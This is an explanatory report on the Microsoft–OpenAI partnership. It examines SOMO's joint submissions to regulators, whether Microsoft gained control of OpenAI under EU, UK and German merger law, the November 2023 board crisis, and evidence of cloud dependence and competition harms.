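# SOMO on the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership: control, dependence and merger review

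## SOMO, the deal and the documents

The Microsoft–OpenAI partnership is a series of investment, supply and licensing agreements that began in July 2019. Under these agreements, Microsoft, the American software and cloud company, has given money and computing power to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and has received rights to OpenAI's technology and a claim on its earnings. Between 2023 and 2025, the competition authorities of Germany, the European Union and the United Kingdom each considered whether the partnership amounted to a merger. All three concluded that they could not review it as one. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, had urged the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, to treat the investment as a competition problem even though it was called a "partnership".

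SOMO (in English, the Centre for Research on Multinational Corporations) is based in Amsterdam and has investigated and campaigned to restrain corporate power since 1973, according to its *About us* page. Most of its money comes from governments and private foundations. SOMO's *Funders* page lists the Dutch and Finnish foreign ministries, the Ford Foundation and the Open Society Foundations among others, and rules out money from corporations and development banks. InfluenceWatch, a website critical of the group, puts SOMO's 2024 income at about €8.7m in its profile *Centre for Research on Multinational Corporations*, with just under half coming from government grants. It also reports that the Trump administration ended a US State Department grant in January 2025. SOMO studies multinationals in general, and technology is one sector among many. SOMO's *Prevent Big Tech’s takeover of genAI*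 explains its interest in generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). It argues that regulators acted too late against the previous generation of digital giants, and that the same few companies already have great influence over the chips and cloud computing that AI needs.

Three SOMO texts discuss the deal, but only the earliest is mainly about it. *Submission to European Commission on Microsoft-OpenAI “partnership” merger inquiry* (ICCL, 2024) is a joint paper of 30 January 2024 that names no individual authors. Ten organisations signed it, with the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) first on the list and SOMO eighth. The article on generative AI accompanied a second joint submission to the Commission. It dates from after February 2024, because it mentions the partnership with the French developer Mistral that Microsoft announced that month. *The real winners of the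 AI Race*, a SOMO study from about mid-2025, looked at 12 AI start-ups and found that most depended on large technology companies for chips, computing and sales. Margarida Silva, a senior technology researcher at SOMO, is the contact for both the article and the study.

### What each side received

OpenAI began as a non-profit. In March 2019 it switched to a "capped-profit" structure, which limited investors' returns, saying it needed capital to pay for computing power. Four months later Microsoft invested $1bn. It invested again in 2021 and in January 2023 announced a third, much larger round, reportedly worth up to $10bn.

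The size of the middle payment is uncertain. ICCL and its co-signatories describe it as similar to the first. Groza, in *AI Partnerships Beyond Control Lessons from the OpenAI-Microsoft Saga*, a commentary for Stanford Law School, gives a reported $2bn for the years between 2019 and 2023 and adds that neither company ever confirmed it. The total is more certain. In its annual report for the year to 30 June 2026, Microsoft put its funding commitments to OpenAI at $13.0bn and the amount it had paid at $11.9bn. The familiar figure of $13bn was therefore the total committed, and Microsoft had not yet paid all of it seven years after its first investment.

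Besides investing in OpenAI, Microsoft became its exclusive cloud provider in 2019 through Azure, the Microsoft business that rents out computing power from its data centres. According to SOMO, the original agreement barred OpenAI from seeking additional cloud infrastructure elsewhere and gave Microsoft the exclusive right to sell access to OpenAI's GPT models through Azure. In September 2020, Microsoft also announced that it had exclusively licensed GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT.

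The scope of that licence was not public. ICCL and its co-signatories asked the Commission to find out whether it covered later models such as GPT-4, and whether Microsoft could see the models' weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) and source code. They also asked whether OpenAI paid the same rates as other Azure customers, and how much of the $13bn investment was a computing budget. The split matters because a dollar that OpenAI must spend on Azure comes back to Microsoft as revenue, so it costs Microsoft less than a dollar of free cash and ties OpenAI more closely to one supplier.

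### Why 49% of the profit is not 49% of the company

For most of this period, Microsoft's financial return was a share of OpenAI's profits. ICCL and its co-signatories, citing the *Financial Times*, put the share at 49%, starting once OpenAI had paid back its early investors, and asked the Commission to establish the precise terms.

A profit share is a contractual right to money, though readers easily mistake one so close to half for near-ownership. A shareholder owns part of the company and has a claim on its value if someone buys it or winds it up, and votes decide who sits on the board. In an ordinary company, each share combines part-ownership with one vote and one slice of the dividend. OpenAI's structure separated these rights. A non-profit board governed the company, and the partnership gave Microsoft no explicit governance rights. The closest Microsoft came to such rights was a non-voting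 observer's seat on the board, which it obtained after the board dismissed and reinstated OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and gave up in July 2024.

The percentage can mislead even as a measure of money, because investors in such deals often recover their outlay first. Suppose, as a simplified example, that Microsoft gains no votes but takes 75% of OpenAI's profits until it has recovered $13bn, and 49% after that. (The 49% comes from press reports; the 75% is an assumption for illustration.) OpenAI has to earn $13bn ÷ 0.75, or about $17.3bn, for Microsoft to recover its $13bn. If OpenAI's profits total $20bn, about $2.7bn remains, and Microsoft's 49% of that is $1.3bn. Microsoft therefore receives about $14.3bn, or 72% of the profit, compared with $9.8bn under a flat 49% share. The example ignores the early investors' repayment and the cap on returns, either of which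 could lower Microsoft's take.

Microsoft still calculates its gains and losses on OpenAI from what it would receive if OpenAI distributed its net assets, even though the profit share has ended. It says it does this because its rights and priorities in a liquidation differ from its ownership interest.

### How the terms loosened

The cloud exclusivity was the first part of the deal to end, and it ended gradually. In June 2024 Microsoft allowed OpenAI to run the Azure AI platform in data centres belonging to Oracle, another cloud company. Groza notes that this was an exception to the exclusivity, not the end of it. On 21 January 2025 Microsoft announced that it would move to a right of first refusal on new computing capacity, which meant it could choose to supply the capacity itself before OpenAI turned to another provider. On the same day OpenAI joined Stargate, a venture that planned to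 spend $500bn on AI infrastructure in the United States over four years.

Accounts of that right differ, which matters for the argument about dependence. Groza describes it as a duty to consult Microsoft first. SOMO reads it more strictly, as allowing OpenAI to use another provider only if Microsoft declined the work. SOMO's reading is closer to what the phrase normally means in a contract, and on that reading Microsoft could keep any new work it was able and willing to take. However, SOMO's study describes the right as still in force, which is now out of date.

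The right lapsed with the agreement that Microsoft (2025) presented on 28 October 2025 as "the next chapter" of the partnership. OpenAI formed a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and reorganised its capital. Directions on Microsoft (2025), a research firm that follows the company, reported that Microsoft received 27% of the equity in the new for-profit entity. Unlike the old 49%, this was a share of the company itself, so it can be compared with other shareholdings. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) summarises the other terms. OpenAI said it would spend $250bn on Azure services, and Microsoft kept exclusive access to OpenAI's models and intellectual property until OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined milestone usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most tasks.

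The licence exclusivity lasted six more months. In February 2026 Amazon's cloud arm became the only outside cloud to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents, and Amazon said it planned to invest $50bn in OpenAI, almost four times Microsoft's whole commitment. Microsoft hinted at a dispute but took no legal action. On 27 April 2026 the two partners amended their agreement again, and the terms that OpenAI (2026) published are the most recent:

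| | Terms from 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cloud | OpenAI may sell all its products on any cloud. Azure remains the primary provider and gets new products first, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them. |
| Licence | Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but no longer exclusively. |
| Revenue share | OpenAI pays Microsoft the same percentage of revenue as before through 2030, up to a total cap, whatever its technical progress. Microsoft stops paying a share to OpenAI. |
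| Ownership | Microsoft remains a major shareholder. |

Foley thought the new freedom to sell elsewhere made official what OpenAI was already doing with Amazon and Google. Her colleague Wes Miller, an analyst, thought the change would also help distract regulators worried about lock-in.

Microsoft's holding has since shrunk slightly, to about 25% on 30 June 2026, counting securities that convert into shares. Microsoft attributes the year's fall to the reorganisation and to OpenAI's other fundraising. The companies' commercial tie has grown as their legal tie has loosened. Microsoft recorded $24.1bn of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including revenue-share payments, which is twice what it had paid into the company since 2019. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reported from Microsoft's filing that revenue from OpenAI was $10bn in the following quarter alone, about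 11% of Microsoft's total revenue and more than it earned from Xbox. These sums exclude the cost of the data centres behind them, but they make it hard to describe the dependence as one-way.

### The two submissions of January 2024

Regulators received the main arguments against the deal while it was still at its most exclusive. The first paper, ARTICLE 19's *Submission to CMA on Microsoft-OpenAI “partnership” merger inquiry* (2024), went to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK competition regulator, on 8 January 2024. Seven organisations signed it, not including SOMO. Three weeks later, all seven signed a version for the European Commission, along with SOMO, AlgorithmWatch and the European DIGITAL SME Alliance. Much of the wording is identical, so many of the arguments SOMO signed had already appeared in the CMA submission.

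Both papers raise the same six issues with the regulators: whether OpenAI competes freely for its own customers, whether Microsoft steers OpenAI's research, exclusive rights to the technology, privileged access to it, other firms' ability to buy OpenAI's products as inputs, and what the signatories call a reverse killer acquisition. In a killer acquisition, a company buys a rival and shuts down its product. In a reverse killer acquisition, the buyer stops or slows its own competing development because it can rely on the target's. The signatories pointed to Cortana, a voice assistant that Microsoft stopped supporting in 2023, as a possible case to investigate.

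The list of detailed questions grew from 22 to 24. The two additions concern the GPT Store, OpenAI's marketplace for customised chatbots, which it introduced on 10 January, two days after the UK paper. The signatories asked what early view Microsoft had of applications there and whether it helped set the terms of access. They also made several older questions more specific, asking for instance what other sources of finance OpenAI could have used in 2019. They added the argument that a Microsoft representative who attends OpenAI's board meetings can learn its development plans, even though Microsoft sells competing products.

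The larger change was legal. In the UK paper, ARTICLE 19 and its co-signatories write of "significant influence" without naming a statutory test. In the paper for the Commission, ICCL and its co-signatories cited the EU Merger Regulation, under which the Commission reviews deals that give one company lasting control over another. They argued that the leadership struggle of November 2023, together with the exclusive arrangements, strongly suggested "decisive influence" under Article 3(2). This is the EU test for control, and on their argument it depends on whether one company has the power, in law or in fact, to determine another's strategic decisions, not on whether the deal is called a "partnership".

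The signatories' second legal argument, largely an alternative to the first, rests on Article 101 of the EU treaty, which prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition. EU law generally treats a parent and a company it controls as a single undertaking, which cannot make an illegal agreement with itself. But the signatories observed that Microsoft and OpenAI take care to present themselves as separate. If they are separate, exclusive supply and licensing between them is an agreement between two independent firms, which the Commission can examine under Article 101. That article requires no change of control, so the Commission's conclusion in June 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI did not resolve this argument.

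## Did Microsoft control OpenAI?

Merger authorities can examine a deal only when one company has gained enough power over another. The European Union, the United Kingdom and Germany set that threshold differently, so the same partnership could be reviewable in one jurisdiction but not in another.

The EU sets the highest threshold for merger review. Article 3 of the EU Merger Regulation, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2004), requires "a change of control on a lasting basis", in the wording given by EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2002)711*. Control can come from rights, contracts or any other means that give one company "the possibility of exercising decisive influence" over another. The possibility is enough, so nobody has to prove that the investor has used its influence.

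The usual evidence that a minority investor has decisive influence is a veto over the budget, the business plan or the appointment of senior managers, according to The Global Legal Post's *European Union*. In an older notice, available in the legal database Lexploria, the Commission accepted that economic dependence could also amount to control in exceptional cases, if very important long-term supply agreements or credit were combined with structural links between the companies. The Commission replaced that notice in 2008, so it is no longer current guidance, but it shows how officials have reasoned about dependence.

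The CMA's decision on the partnership, *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), sets out the three levels of control in UK merger law. Material influence is the ability to affect a company's policy, for instance by vetoing proposals. Policy means how the company behaves in the market, including its strategic direction. De facto control is the ability to determine that policy. The highest level is a controlling interest, which normally means a majority of votes. The CMA can review a deal when an investor first reaches any of these levels or moves to a higher one.

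The EU and UK levels of influence do not match exactly. In the EU, a veto over the business plan can amount to decisive influence, because the company needs a plan the investor will accept. The CMA gives vetoes as an example of material influence, a lower level. In general, though, the CMA and the German authority can review weaker links than the Commission can. The German authority needs only a "material competitive influence".

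### The argument in the joint submission

ICCL and its co-signatories, SOMO among them, based their claim of decisive influence on three premises:

1. Authorities should judge control by how a relationship works in practice, however carefully lawyers have drafted the contracts.
2. In November 2023 Microsoft put heavy pressure on OpenAI's board to take back Sam Altman and then offered jobs to Altman and every other employee, which forced the board to back down.
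3. Microsoft's money, its role as exclusive cloud provider and its privileged access to OpenAI's technology give it leverage all the time, not only in a crisis.

The principle that practice counts more than labels is uncontroversial. The EU definition of control covers "any other means", and the CMA also puts commercial reality above legal form. The dispute is about the facts, for which the signatories had only press reports in January 2024. The article they cited to show that the board gave in is dated 19 November 2023, two days before it did so.

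Much better evidence has appeared since. The CMA obtained internal documents from both companies, although it blacked out many details in the published decision. More came from the lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission and Microsoft of helping. The technology news site GeekWire reviewed more than 200 of the court documents and warned that they were a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims. They are therefore more likely to overstate Microsoft's influence than to understate it. The trial in May 2026 did not settle the matter. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that jurors decided Musk had sued too late and never reached the question about Microsoft. Fortune (2026) reported that the court also dismissed the claim against Microsoft.

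### The board crisis, 17–21 November 2023

At the start of November OpenAI's non-profit board had six members: Altman, his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo.

On Friday 17 November, the board dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as a director. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, called Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its technology chief, Kevin Scott, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. The CMA later found that the board had acted without consulting Microsoft and for reasons unrelated to the partnership. Brockman resigned within hours. Scott wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would leave too.

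On Saturday 18 November, Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea". By evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and were ready to register it on Monday morning. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that the company could use it to "support Sam in whatever way is needed".

On Sunday 19 November, the board replaced Murati, its first choice as interim chief executive, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Shortly before midnight in California, Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to run a new AI research lab.

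On Monday 20 November, a large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened in a petition to resign and move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and stepped down.

At 6:31 a.m. on Tuesday 21 November, Scott publicly confirmed that Microsoft would hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to come. During the day, Altman discussed possible new directors with Nadella, Scott and Smith by text. At about 10 p.m., OpenAI announced that Altman would return, with a board made up of D'Angelo and two new members, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

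### Who forced the board to give way?

The main rival explanation for Altman's return is pressure from staff. They began threatening to leave on Friday, before Microsoft had offered anything, and staff and executives organised the petition themselves. The CMA gave this a lot of weight, calling Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events" and noting that it had very little direct contact with the directors. But the CMA accepted that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support.

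Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff strengthened their threat to resign. Employees who left stood to lose valuable unvested shares. Microsoft estimated that hiring the team and matching those losses would cost roughly $25bn, a figure Nadella confirmed in a deposition. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reported a figure of up to $29bn from Nadella's trial testimony. An offer on that scale greatly reduced what employees would lose by resigning, which made their petition much harder for the directors to dismiss as a bluff.

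Nadella evidently thought a rival could have made the same job offers. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that he made them to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. If Google could have made the same offers, Microsoft's power that weekend came mostly from its wealth and the demand for AI researchers rather than from its contracts with OpenAI, and being able to hire away a company's staff does not amount to controlling the company.

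However, Microsoft already held a licence to OpenAI's technology and ran the computers OpenAI depended on, so staff could have continued much of the same work there, which Google could not have offered. Nadella had said of OpenAI in a podcast interview that "we are below them, above them and around them". He testified at the trial that the remark was about technology, and that Microsoft would still have had its position if OpenAI had imploded. His explanation partly supports the signatories, because it describes an advantage that came from the partnership.

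Pressure from an investor is weaker evidence of control, because any large investor would have wanted to stop OpenAI from collapsing. Nadella denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman.

### The text messages about directors

The messages of 21 November are the best new evidence for the signatories' case. GeekWire published the names in them after an uncensored version appeared at the trial. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to competitors. Scott wrote "strong strong no" about Greene. Neither candidate joined the board, but Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella suggested, joined in March 2024.

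GeekWire called this "something closer to a shadow veto". However, Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored the suggestions. Summers also got a seat even though Microsoft's Smith considered him "too risky". Altman had replied that the choice was acceptable in the circumstances. The CMA had already concluded that OpenAI consulted Microsoft only indirectly, through Altman, and that Microsoft's role was not decisive.

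In the messages, Microsoft was screening out people connected to its rivals, which goes beyond protecting its investment. But the messages record one day's bargaining, when Altman needed Microsoft's support to return to OpenAI. They do not establish that Microsoft had a continuing power to choose OpenAI's directors, which the phrase "on a lasting basis" would require.

Microsoft did not gain a vote on OpenAI's board either. On 29 November, Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI's ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company's rivals*, cited reports that no investor would have a board seat. That evening OpenAI announced Microsoft's non-voting observer seat, which Microsoft had pushed for, according to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024). When Microsoft gave up the seat, it said it had seen "significant progress" and no longer needed the seat.

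Microsoft's 2019 and 2021 agreements with OpenAI had given it a stronger right, to appoint a full director to the non-profit's board. Microsoft never used this right, and the 2023 agreements, which came with by far its largest investment in OpenAI, dropped it.

### Leverage in ordinary times

If Microsoft had lasting control, there should also be evidence of it outside the crisis. Its clearest formal power is a veto dating from its first investment. An internal OpenAI memo of June 2019 gave investors approval rights over "Major Decisions", which included changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Approval required a majority by amount invested. Microsoft had contributed 85% of the money, so none of these decisions could pass without its approval.

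This power mattered in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to reorganise as a public benefit corporation. A funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on the reorganisation, which needed Microsoft's approval. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that the company had "zero voting rights" but that its approval rights covered the reorganisation. Still, investors commonly protect themselves against the decisions on the list, and the CMA described Microsoft's rights as generally typical of a financial investor. Vetoes over the budget, the business plan or the choice of managers usually show decisive influence under EU law, but the reported list includes none of them.

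Microsoft's money also affected how OpenAI did business. Murati's notes from 2022 record a revenue target of $100m. Altman had told staff that Nadella and Scott said OpenAI needed to reach it to justify the next investment, and the company expanded its sales operation in response. In January 2023 Altman asked Nadella whether Microsoft had "any preference" about when OpenAI should start charging for ChatGPT. Nadella answered that sooner was best, and the paid version launched on 1 February. Altman had already hoped to launch it by the end of January, so the exchange is better evidence that he deferred to Microsoft than that Microsoft gave him an order.

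These examples also show how little the non-profit board knew about OpenAI's operations, even though it formally controlled the company. Two directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. This supports the signatories' view that formal independence meant little, though Altman gained from the board's weakness at least as much as Microsoft did.

The CMA found stronger signs of pressure in its own documents. Microsoft's control of computing power had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with some companies that used other cloud providers. In early 2023, OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a firm whose software competed with a Microsoft product, but the collaboration did not go ahead. A deal to put ChatGPT features on Apple devices went ahead, apparently because Microsoft was content with it.

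OpenAI's account changed during the investigation. It first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither de facto control nor even material influence over it. In September 2024 it made a further submission on Microsoft's position in relation to five "critical inputs", with examples of how Microsoft had used them as leverage. Earlier, OpenAI had a reason to play down Microsoft's power, but by then it was preparing to reorganise and wanted better terms, which gave it a reason to play that power up.

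Microsoft has consistently denied control. Nadella testified that the agreement gave Microsoft rights to intellectual property but not control over OpenAI (Redmond Channel Partner, 2026, citing the *Wall Street Journal*). According to GeekWire, he also told the court that Microsoft had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" by leaving so much of its core AI development to that company. Because OpenAI could also hurt Microsoft, Microsoft's leverage is weaker evidence that it could dictate OpenAI's decisions.

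### Three authorities, three reasons

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, decided first, on 25 September 2023, almost two months before the board crisis. It concluded in *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control* that Microsoft had gained material competitive influence in 2019, or at the latest in 2021. That met the German definition of a merger, but the companies had to notify it only if OpenAI had substantial activities in Germany, which it did not until 2023. By then, only a deeper link between the companies would have triggered a new duty to notify, and the authority found that the link had not deepened. It promised to look again if Microsoft's influence increased. The signatories argued that the events of November met that condition.

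Margrethe Vestager, then the European Commission's competition chief, gave the Commission's conclusion in a speech on 28 June 2024, which IEU Monitoring (2024) republished. The 2023 investment, Altman's dismissal and return, and the observer seat had prompted the review. The key question was whether Microsoft had acquired lasting control of OpenAI, and Vestager said that "after a thorough review we concluded that such was not the case". ABC News' *European Union's competition boss signals fresh AI scrutiny for Microsoft-OpenAI deal* reported that Microsoft welcomed the finding.

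Vestager did not explain how the Commission weighed the evidence, so outsiders cannot check its reasoning against the signatories' argument. The Commission found no lasting control even though Microsoft still had its observer and most of its cloud exclusivity at the time. It then asked about the exclusive terms under other competition rules.

The CMA's decision of 5 March 2025 is the only one of the three with a long published analysis. Its reasoning had four steps.

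The CMA believed that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since its first investment in 2019, and Microsoft acknowledged this during the investigation. The CMA had not investigated at the time because the industry was young and OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. When Microsoft sent it a briefing note about the new agreements in February 2023, the CMA again decided not to investigate, because it thought the level of influence had probably not changed.

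That history narrowed what the CMA could review. It normally has four months from a merger, or from learning the important facts, to refer it for an in-depth investigation, so the deadline for the influence Microsoft acquired in 2019 had long passed. Only an increase to de facto control could create a new relevant merger situation. Microsoft's admission therefore did it little harm. Its influence could also grow from slight to very strong without a review, as long as it stopped short of determining OpenAI's policy.

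The CMA then examined investment and governance, computing power, and intellectual property. It found that Microsoft had a "high degree" of influence overall and used it to align OpenAI's plans with its own commercial aims. But OpenAI had found new investors, pursued business with other companies and obtained computing power elsewhere, sometimes against Microsoft's interests. The CMA concluded that Microsoft could not determine OpenAI's commercial policy.

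Finally, the CMA considered the January 2025 renegotiation, which had loosened the cloud exclusivity. It saw important limits to the change, because Microsoft remained the only supplier for OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies build on its models, and could still use computing power to exert a high degree of influence. But OpenAI relied on Microsoft less than before, and the CMA singled this out in explaining its conclusion.

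The decision covers what Microsoft "currently" controlled. The CMA did not say what it would have decided in December 2023, when it began examining the partnership, but its emphasis on the new terms suggests that the decision would have been closer then. The law firm Macfarlanes, in *Open and shut?*, noted that the companies may have changed their terms partly in response to the investigation. If so, the CMA's scrutiny helped reduce Microsoft's influence over OpenAI, which weakened the case for a formal review.

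The length of the process also attracted criticism. The CMA spent 15 months on the case, but its formal merger inquiry opened on 4 March 2025 and closed the next day. Foxglove, a British campaign group that had signed both joint submissions, said the outcome showed that the CMA had been "defanged". The Law Society Gazette's *Britain ends probe into Microsoft’s AI deal* (2025), which took the remark from the BBC, added that Foxglove had cited the government's call for regulators to help economic growth. Macfarlanes thought the facts supported the decision but suspected that the CMA was also relieved to avoid a contentious review at such a time. The CMA's published reasons are enough to explain the result, and neither comment is evidence that politics changed it.

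Those reasons concern only whether the CMA had the power to review the partnership. The CMA did not decide whether the partnership harmed competition, and it said twice that its conclusion was not a finding that "no competition concerns arise from its operation".

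## Dependence on Microsoft's cloud and harm to competition

A company can make its own decisions and still depend on one supplier. If an airline can fly from only one airport, the airport can raise its charges even though it has no say in the airline's routes or fares. This kind of dependence is not itself a deal that merger authorities can review, but it can still fall under Article 101 of the EU treaty, or under Article 102, which prohibits companies from abusing a dominant position.

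The more a company would lose by leaving a supplier, the more it depends on that supplier. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report by the US Federal Trade Commission, gives some evidence of such dependence in OpenAI's case. It reports that OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and that changes to OpenAI's published code suggest it was still moving 17 months later. Microsoft also built a supercomputer solely for OpenAI to train its models. Even without an exclusive contract, leaving Azure would have meant another long migration while competitors released new models.

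### How the alleged harms would work

ICCL and its co-signatories predicted higher prices, less choice and less innovation, but phrased most of their specific concerns as questions for the Commission to investigate.

One concern was that Microsoft, as exclusive provider, could keep rival clouds from doing business with OpenAI. Data centres cost billions before they earn anything, and a large customer with a long contract makes them safer to build. If a leading AI developer can buy from only one cloud provider, the others may build less and become weaker competitors for everyone else's business too. This is a form of foreclosure, which means shutting rivals out of supplies or customers they need to compete. The size of the effect depends on market conditions. Amazon told investors in October 2024 that almost every company had more demand for AI than capacity to meet it. A provider that can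 sell everything it builds loses little in the short run when it can't serve one customer.

Foreclosure can also work through the models themselves. If Microsoft can stop rival clouds from offering GPT models, or software companies from building them into products that compete with Microsoft Office, customers who want the models have a reason to move to Azure, where they may then buy other services. SOMO reports that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's Claude model for its historical archives from the models available on Amazon's cloud, because EU institutions had a purchasing agreement with Amazon. While Microsoft held its exclusive rights, a customer limited to Amazon's cloud could not have chosen GPT. However, OpenAI also always sold access to its models directly, and companies such as Snap built products on them, so the exclusion was never complete.

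The signatories also worried that Microsoft could gain confidential information by attending OpenAI's board meetings and running the computers OpenAI uses. A company that knows a competitor's launch plans and customer numbers can time and price its own products accordingly. OpenAI also has less reason to invest in new ideas if it expects Microsoft to copy them.

A reverse killer acquisition is harder to detect because the harm is a product the buyer never develops. The signatories pointed to Cortana and asked which other AI products Microsoft had dropped since the partnership began, which research teams had shrunk, and whether Cortana staff had moved to OpenAI-related work. Cortana alone is a weak example, because Microsoft had good reason to replace an older voice assistant once much better technology existed, whoever had developed it. Competition suffered only if Microsoft would otherwise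 have built a strong language model of its own. The signatories raised a similar question about OpenAI, which in March 2023 shut down Codex, the model behind Microsoft's coding assistant GitHub Copilot. In that case, the missing competitor would be a coding product sold by OpenAI.

### SOMO's study of 12 start-ups

In July 2025 SOMO published evidence on how widely AI developers use the large technology companies. Margarida Silva did the research on a fellowship. The European AI & Society Fund's *Margarida Silva* describes the fellowship as applying "follow the money" techniques to the value chain of AI start-ups, which runs from chips and data centres to the platforms where companies sell AI models. Its stated aim was to identify "chokepoints created by Big Tech firms", so the project began with a view about what it expected to find.

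SOMO mapped the chips, computing infrastructure, data sources, data workers and capital behind the 12 most valuable generative AI start-ups. Eleven used Nvidia chips. Ten relied on Amazon, Microsoft or Google for infrastructure, and nine sold their models through those companies' platforms. In *Brussels AI ambitions risk fuelling Big Tech dominance, watchdog warns*, Armangau quotes Silva as saying that the start-ups "look like fresh challengers" but depend on Nvidia and the three cloud companies.

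The ten start-ups that SOMO counts as relying on the big clouds depend on them to very different degrees. SOMO describes three start-ups that tried alternatives. Elon Musk's xAI built a very large data centre in Memphis, the German developer Aleph Alpha built a small one and rented more capacity from Oracle and others, and Hugging Face trained its Bloom model on a French public supercomputer. Only two of the 12 start-ups fall outside the count, so it must include at least one of these three. There is a case for including them, since xAI also rented from Amazon and Hugging Face trained another model on Amazon's cloud. But a company that rents capacity to supplement its own data centre is much less dependent than one whose contract forbids it to use other providers.

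The figure for sales platforms may understate the large companies' reach. Three start-ups did not sell through these platforms, but Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff and bought its intellectual property, and Amazon had done the same with Adept. Only the third, Aleph Alpha, had mostly avoided ties to the large companies.

Choosing start-ups by value probably also affected the results. Valuations rise with large funding rounds, and the cloud companies have been among the biggest investors, so the sample is likely to favour start-ups with ties to them. Smaller developers may have fewer such partnerships, although many presumably rent cloud services from the same companies.

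More fundamentally, using a supplier does not prove dependence on it. A start-up that rents from Amazon but could move to Google next month does not depend on Amazon. Researchers would need the contract terms, prices and switching costs to tell whether it could move. Counting the start-ups that use a supplier also does not measure harm to competition. Three cloud providers competing hard for AI start-ups could give them cheaper computing, and SOMO reports that they offered discounts on multi-year contracts. The highest figure, for Nvidia, has little bearing on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI.

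The study's best evidence on OpenAI is the contract that for years kept it from seeking other cloud suppliers. According to the wider survey, OpenAI would also have had few alternatives. Few newcomers could match the roughly €672bn that Amazon, Google and Microsoft together spent on land, buildings and equipment between 2015 and 2024. SOMO also notes that Microsoft rushed to host models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and later announced that it would host xAI's, even though both companies competed with OpenAI. Microsoft was evidently willing to earn money from whichever models its customers preferred, which counts against any suggestion that it used Azure to shut out OpenAI's competitors.

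### What the authorities found

Unlike SOMO, the FTC could order companies to hand over documents. Its staff studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic, using material the five companies supplied up to September 2024. They found that the deals committed the AI developers to spend much of the money they received on their investor's cloud. One cloud company noted that this arrangement carried little risk, because it could resell the capacity or use it internally if its partner ran out of money.

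The FTC documents support the concern about confidential information. At least one cloud company could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. One cloud company called its partnership a "crystal ball" for predicting what infrastructure AI would need.

The documents contain evidence both for and against reverse killer acquisitions. Executives at one cloud company agreed that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI when they had already invested in a partner, which is close to what the signatories suspected. But at least one company described its partnerships as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. If that was the plan, the partnerships were a way into the market. The FTC withheld the companies' names in these passages, so outsiders cannot tell whether either remark came from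 Microsoft.

FTC staff also identified a possible harm to other AI developers, who may have to wait for computing power if large partners take most of a scarce supply. One cloud company wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed computing power in short bursts. The staff did not establish that the partnerships had caused such delays, and they stressed that their report was not a formal legal or economic analysis. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) considered the report's significance uncertain under the Trump administration because the FTC had conducted the study under President Biden.

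The European Commission's questions came closer to the signatories' complaint. In March 2024 it sent questions to several large companies active in AI, and in June it followed up with a request about the Microsoft–OpenAI agreement. ABC News reported that the Commission wanted to know whether "certain exclusivity clauses could have a negative effect on competitors". Stolton (2024) explained in *The EU plans to grill Microsoft rivals about the $13 billion* that such preliminary questions sometimes lead to a formal investigation, and that a company found to have broken the rules can be fined up to 10% of its revenue.

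The request has no publicly known outcome, so it is unclear whether the Commission found anything wrong or closed the file. SOMO wrote a year later that no competition authority had yet intervened over the large companies' role in AI. Microsoft has since given up the exclusive terms. The Commission can still penalise past conduct, but it has less reason to bring a difficult case over clauses that no longer apply.

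The CMA examined the cloud market as a whole, separately from its merger review. Its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) concluded on 31 July 2025 that competition in the UK was not working well. Microsoft and Amazon together received up to 70% of customers' spending, according to National Technology News' *CMA finds Amazon and Microsoft harming competition in UK cloud market*, and technical and commercial barriers made it hard to switch providers. The CMA also found that Microsoft's software licensing made Amazon and Google less competitive in cloud services.

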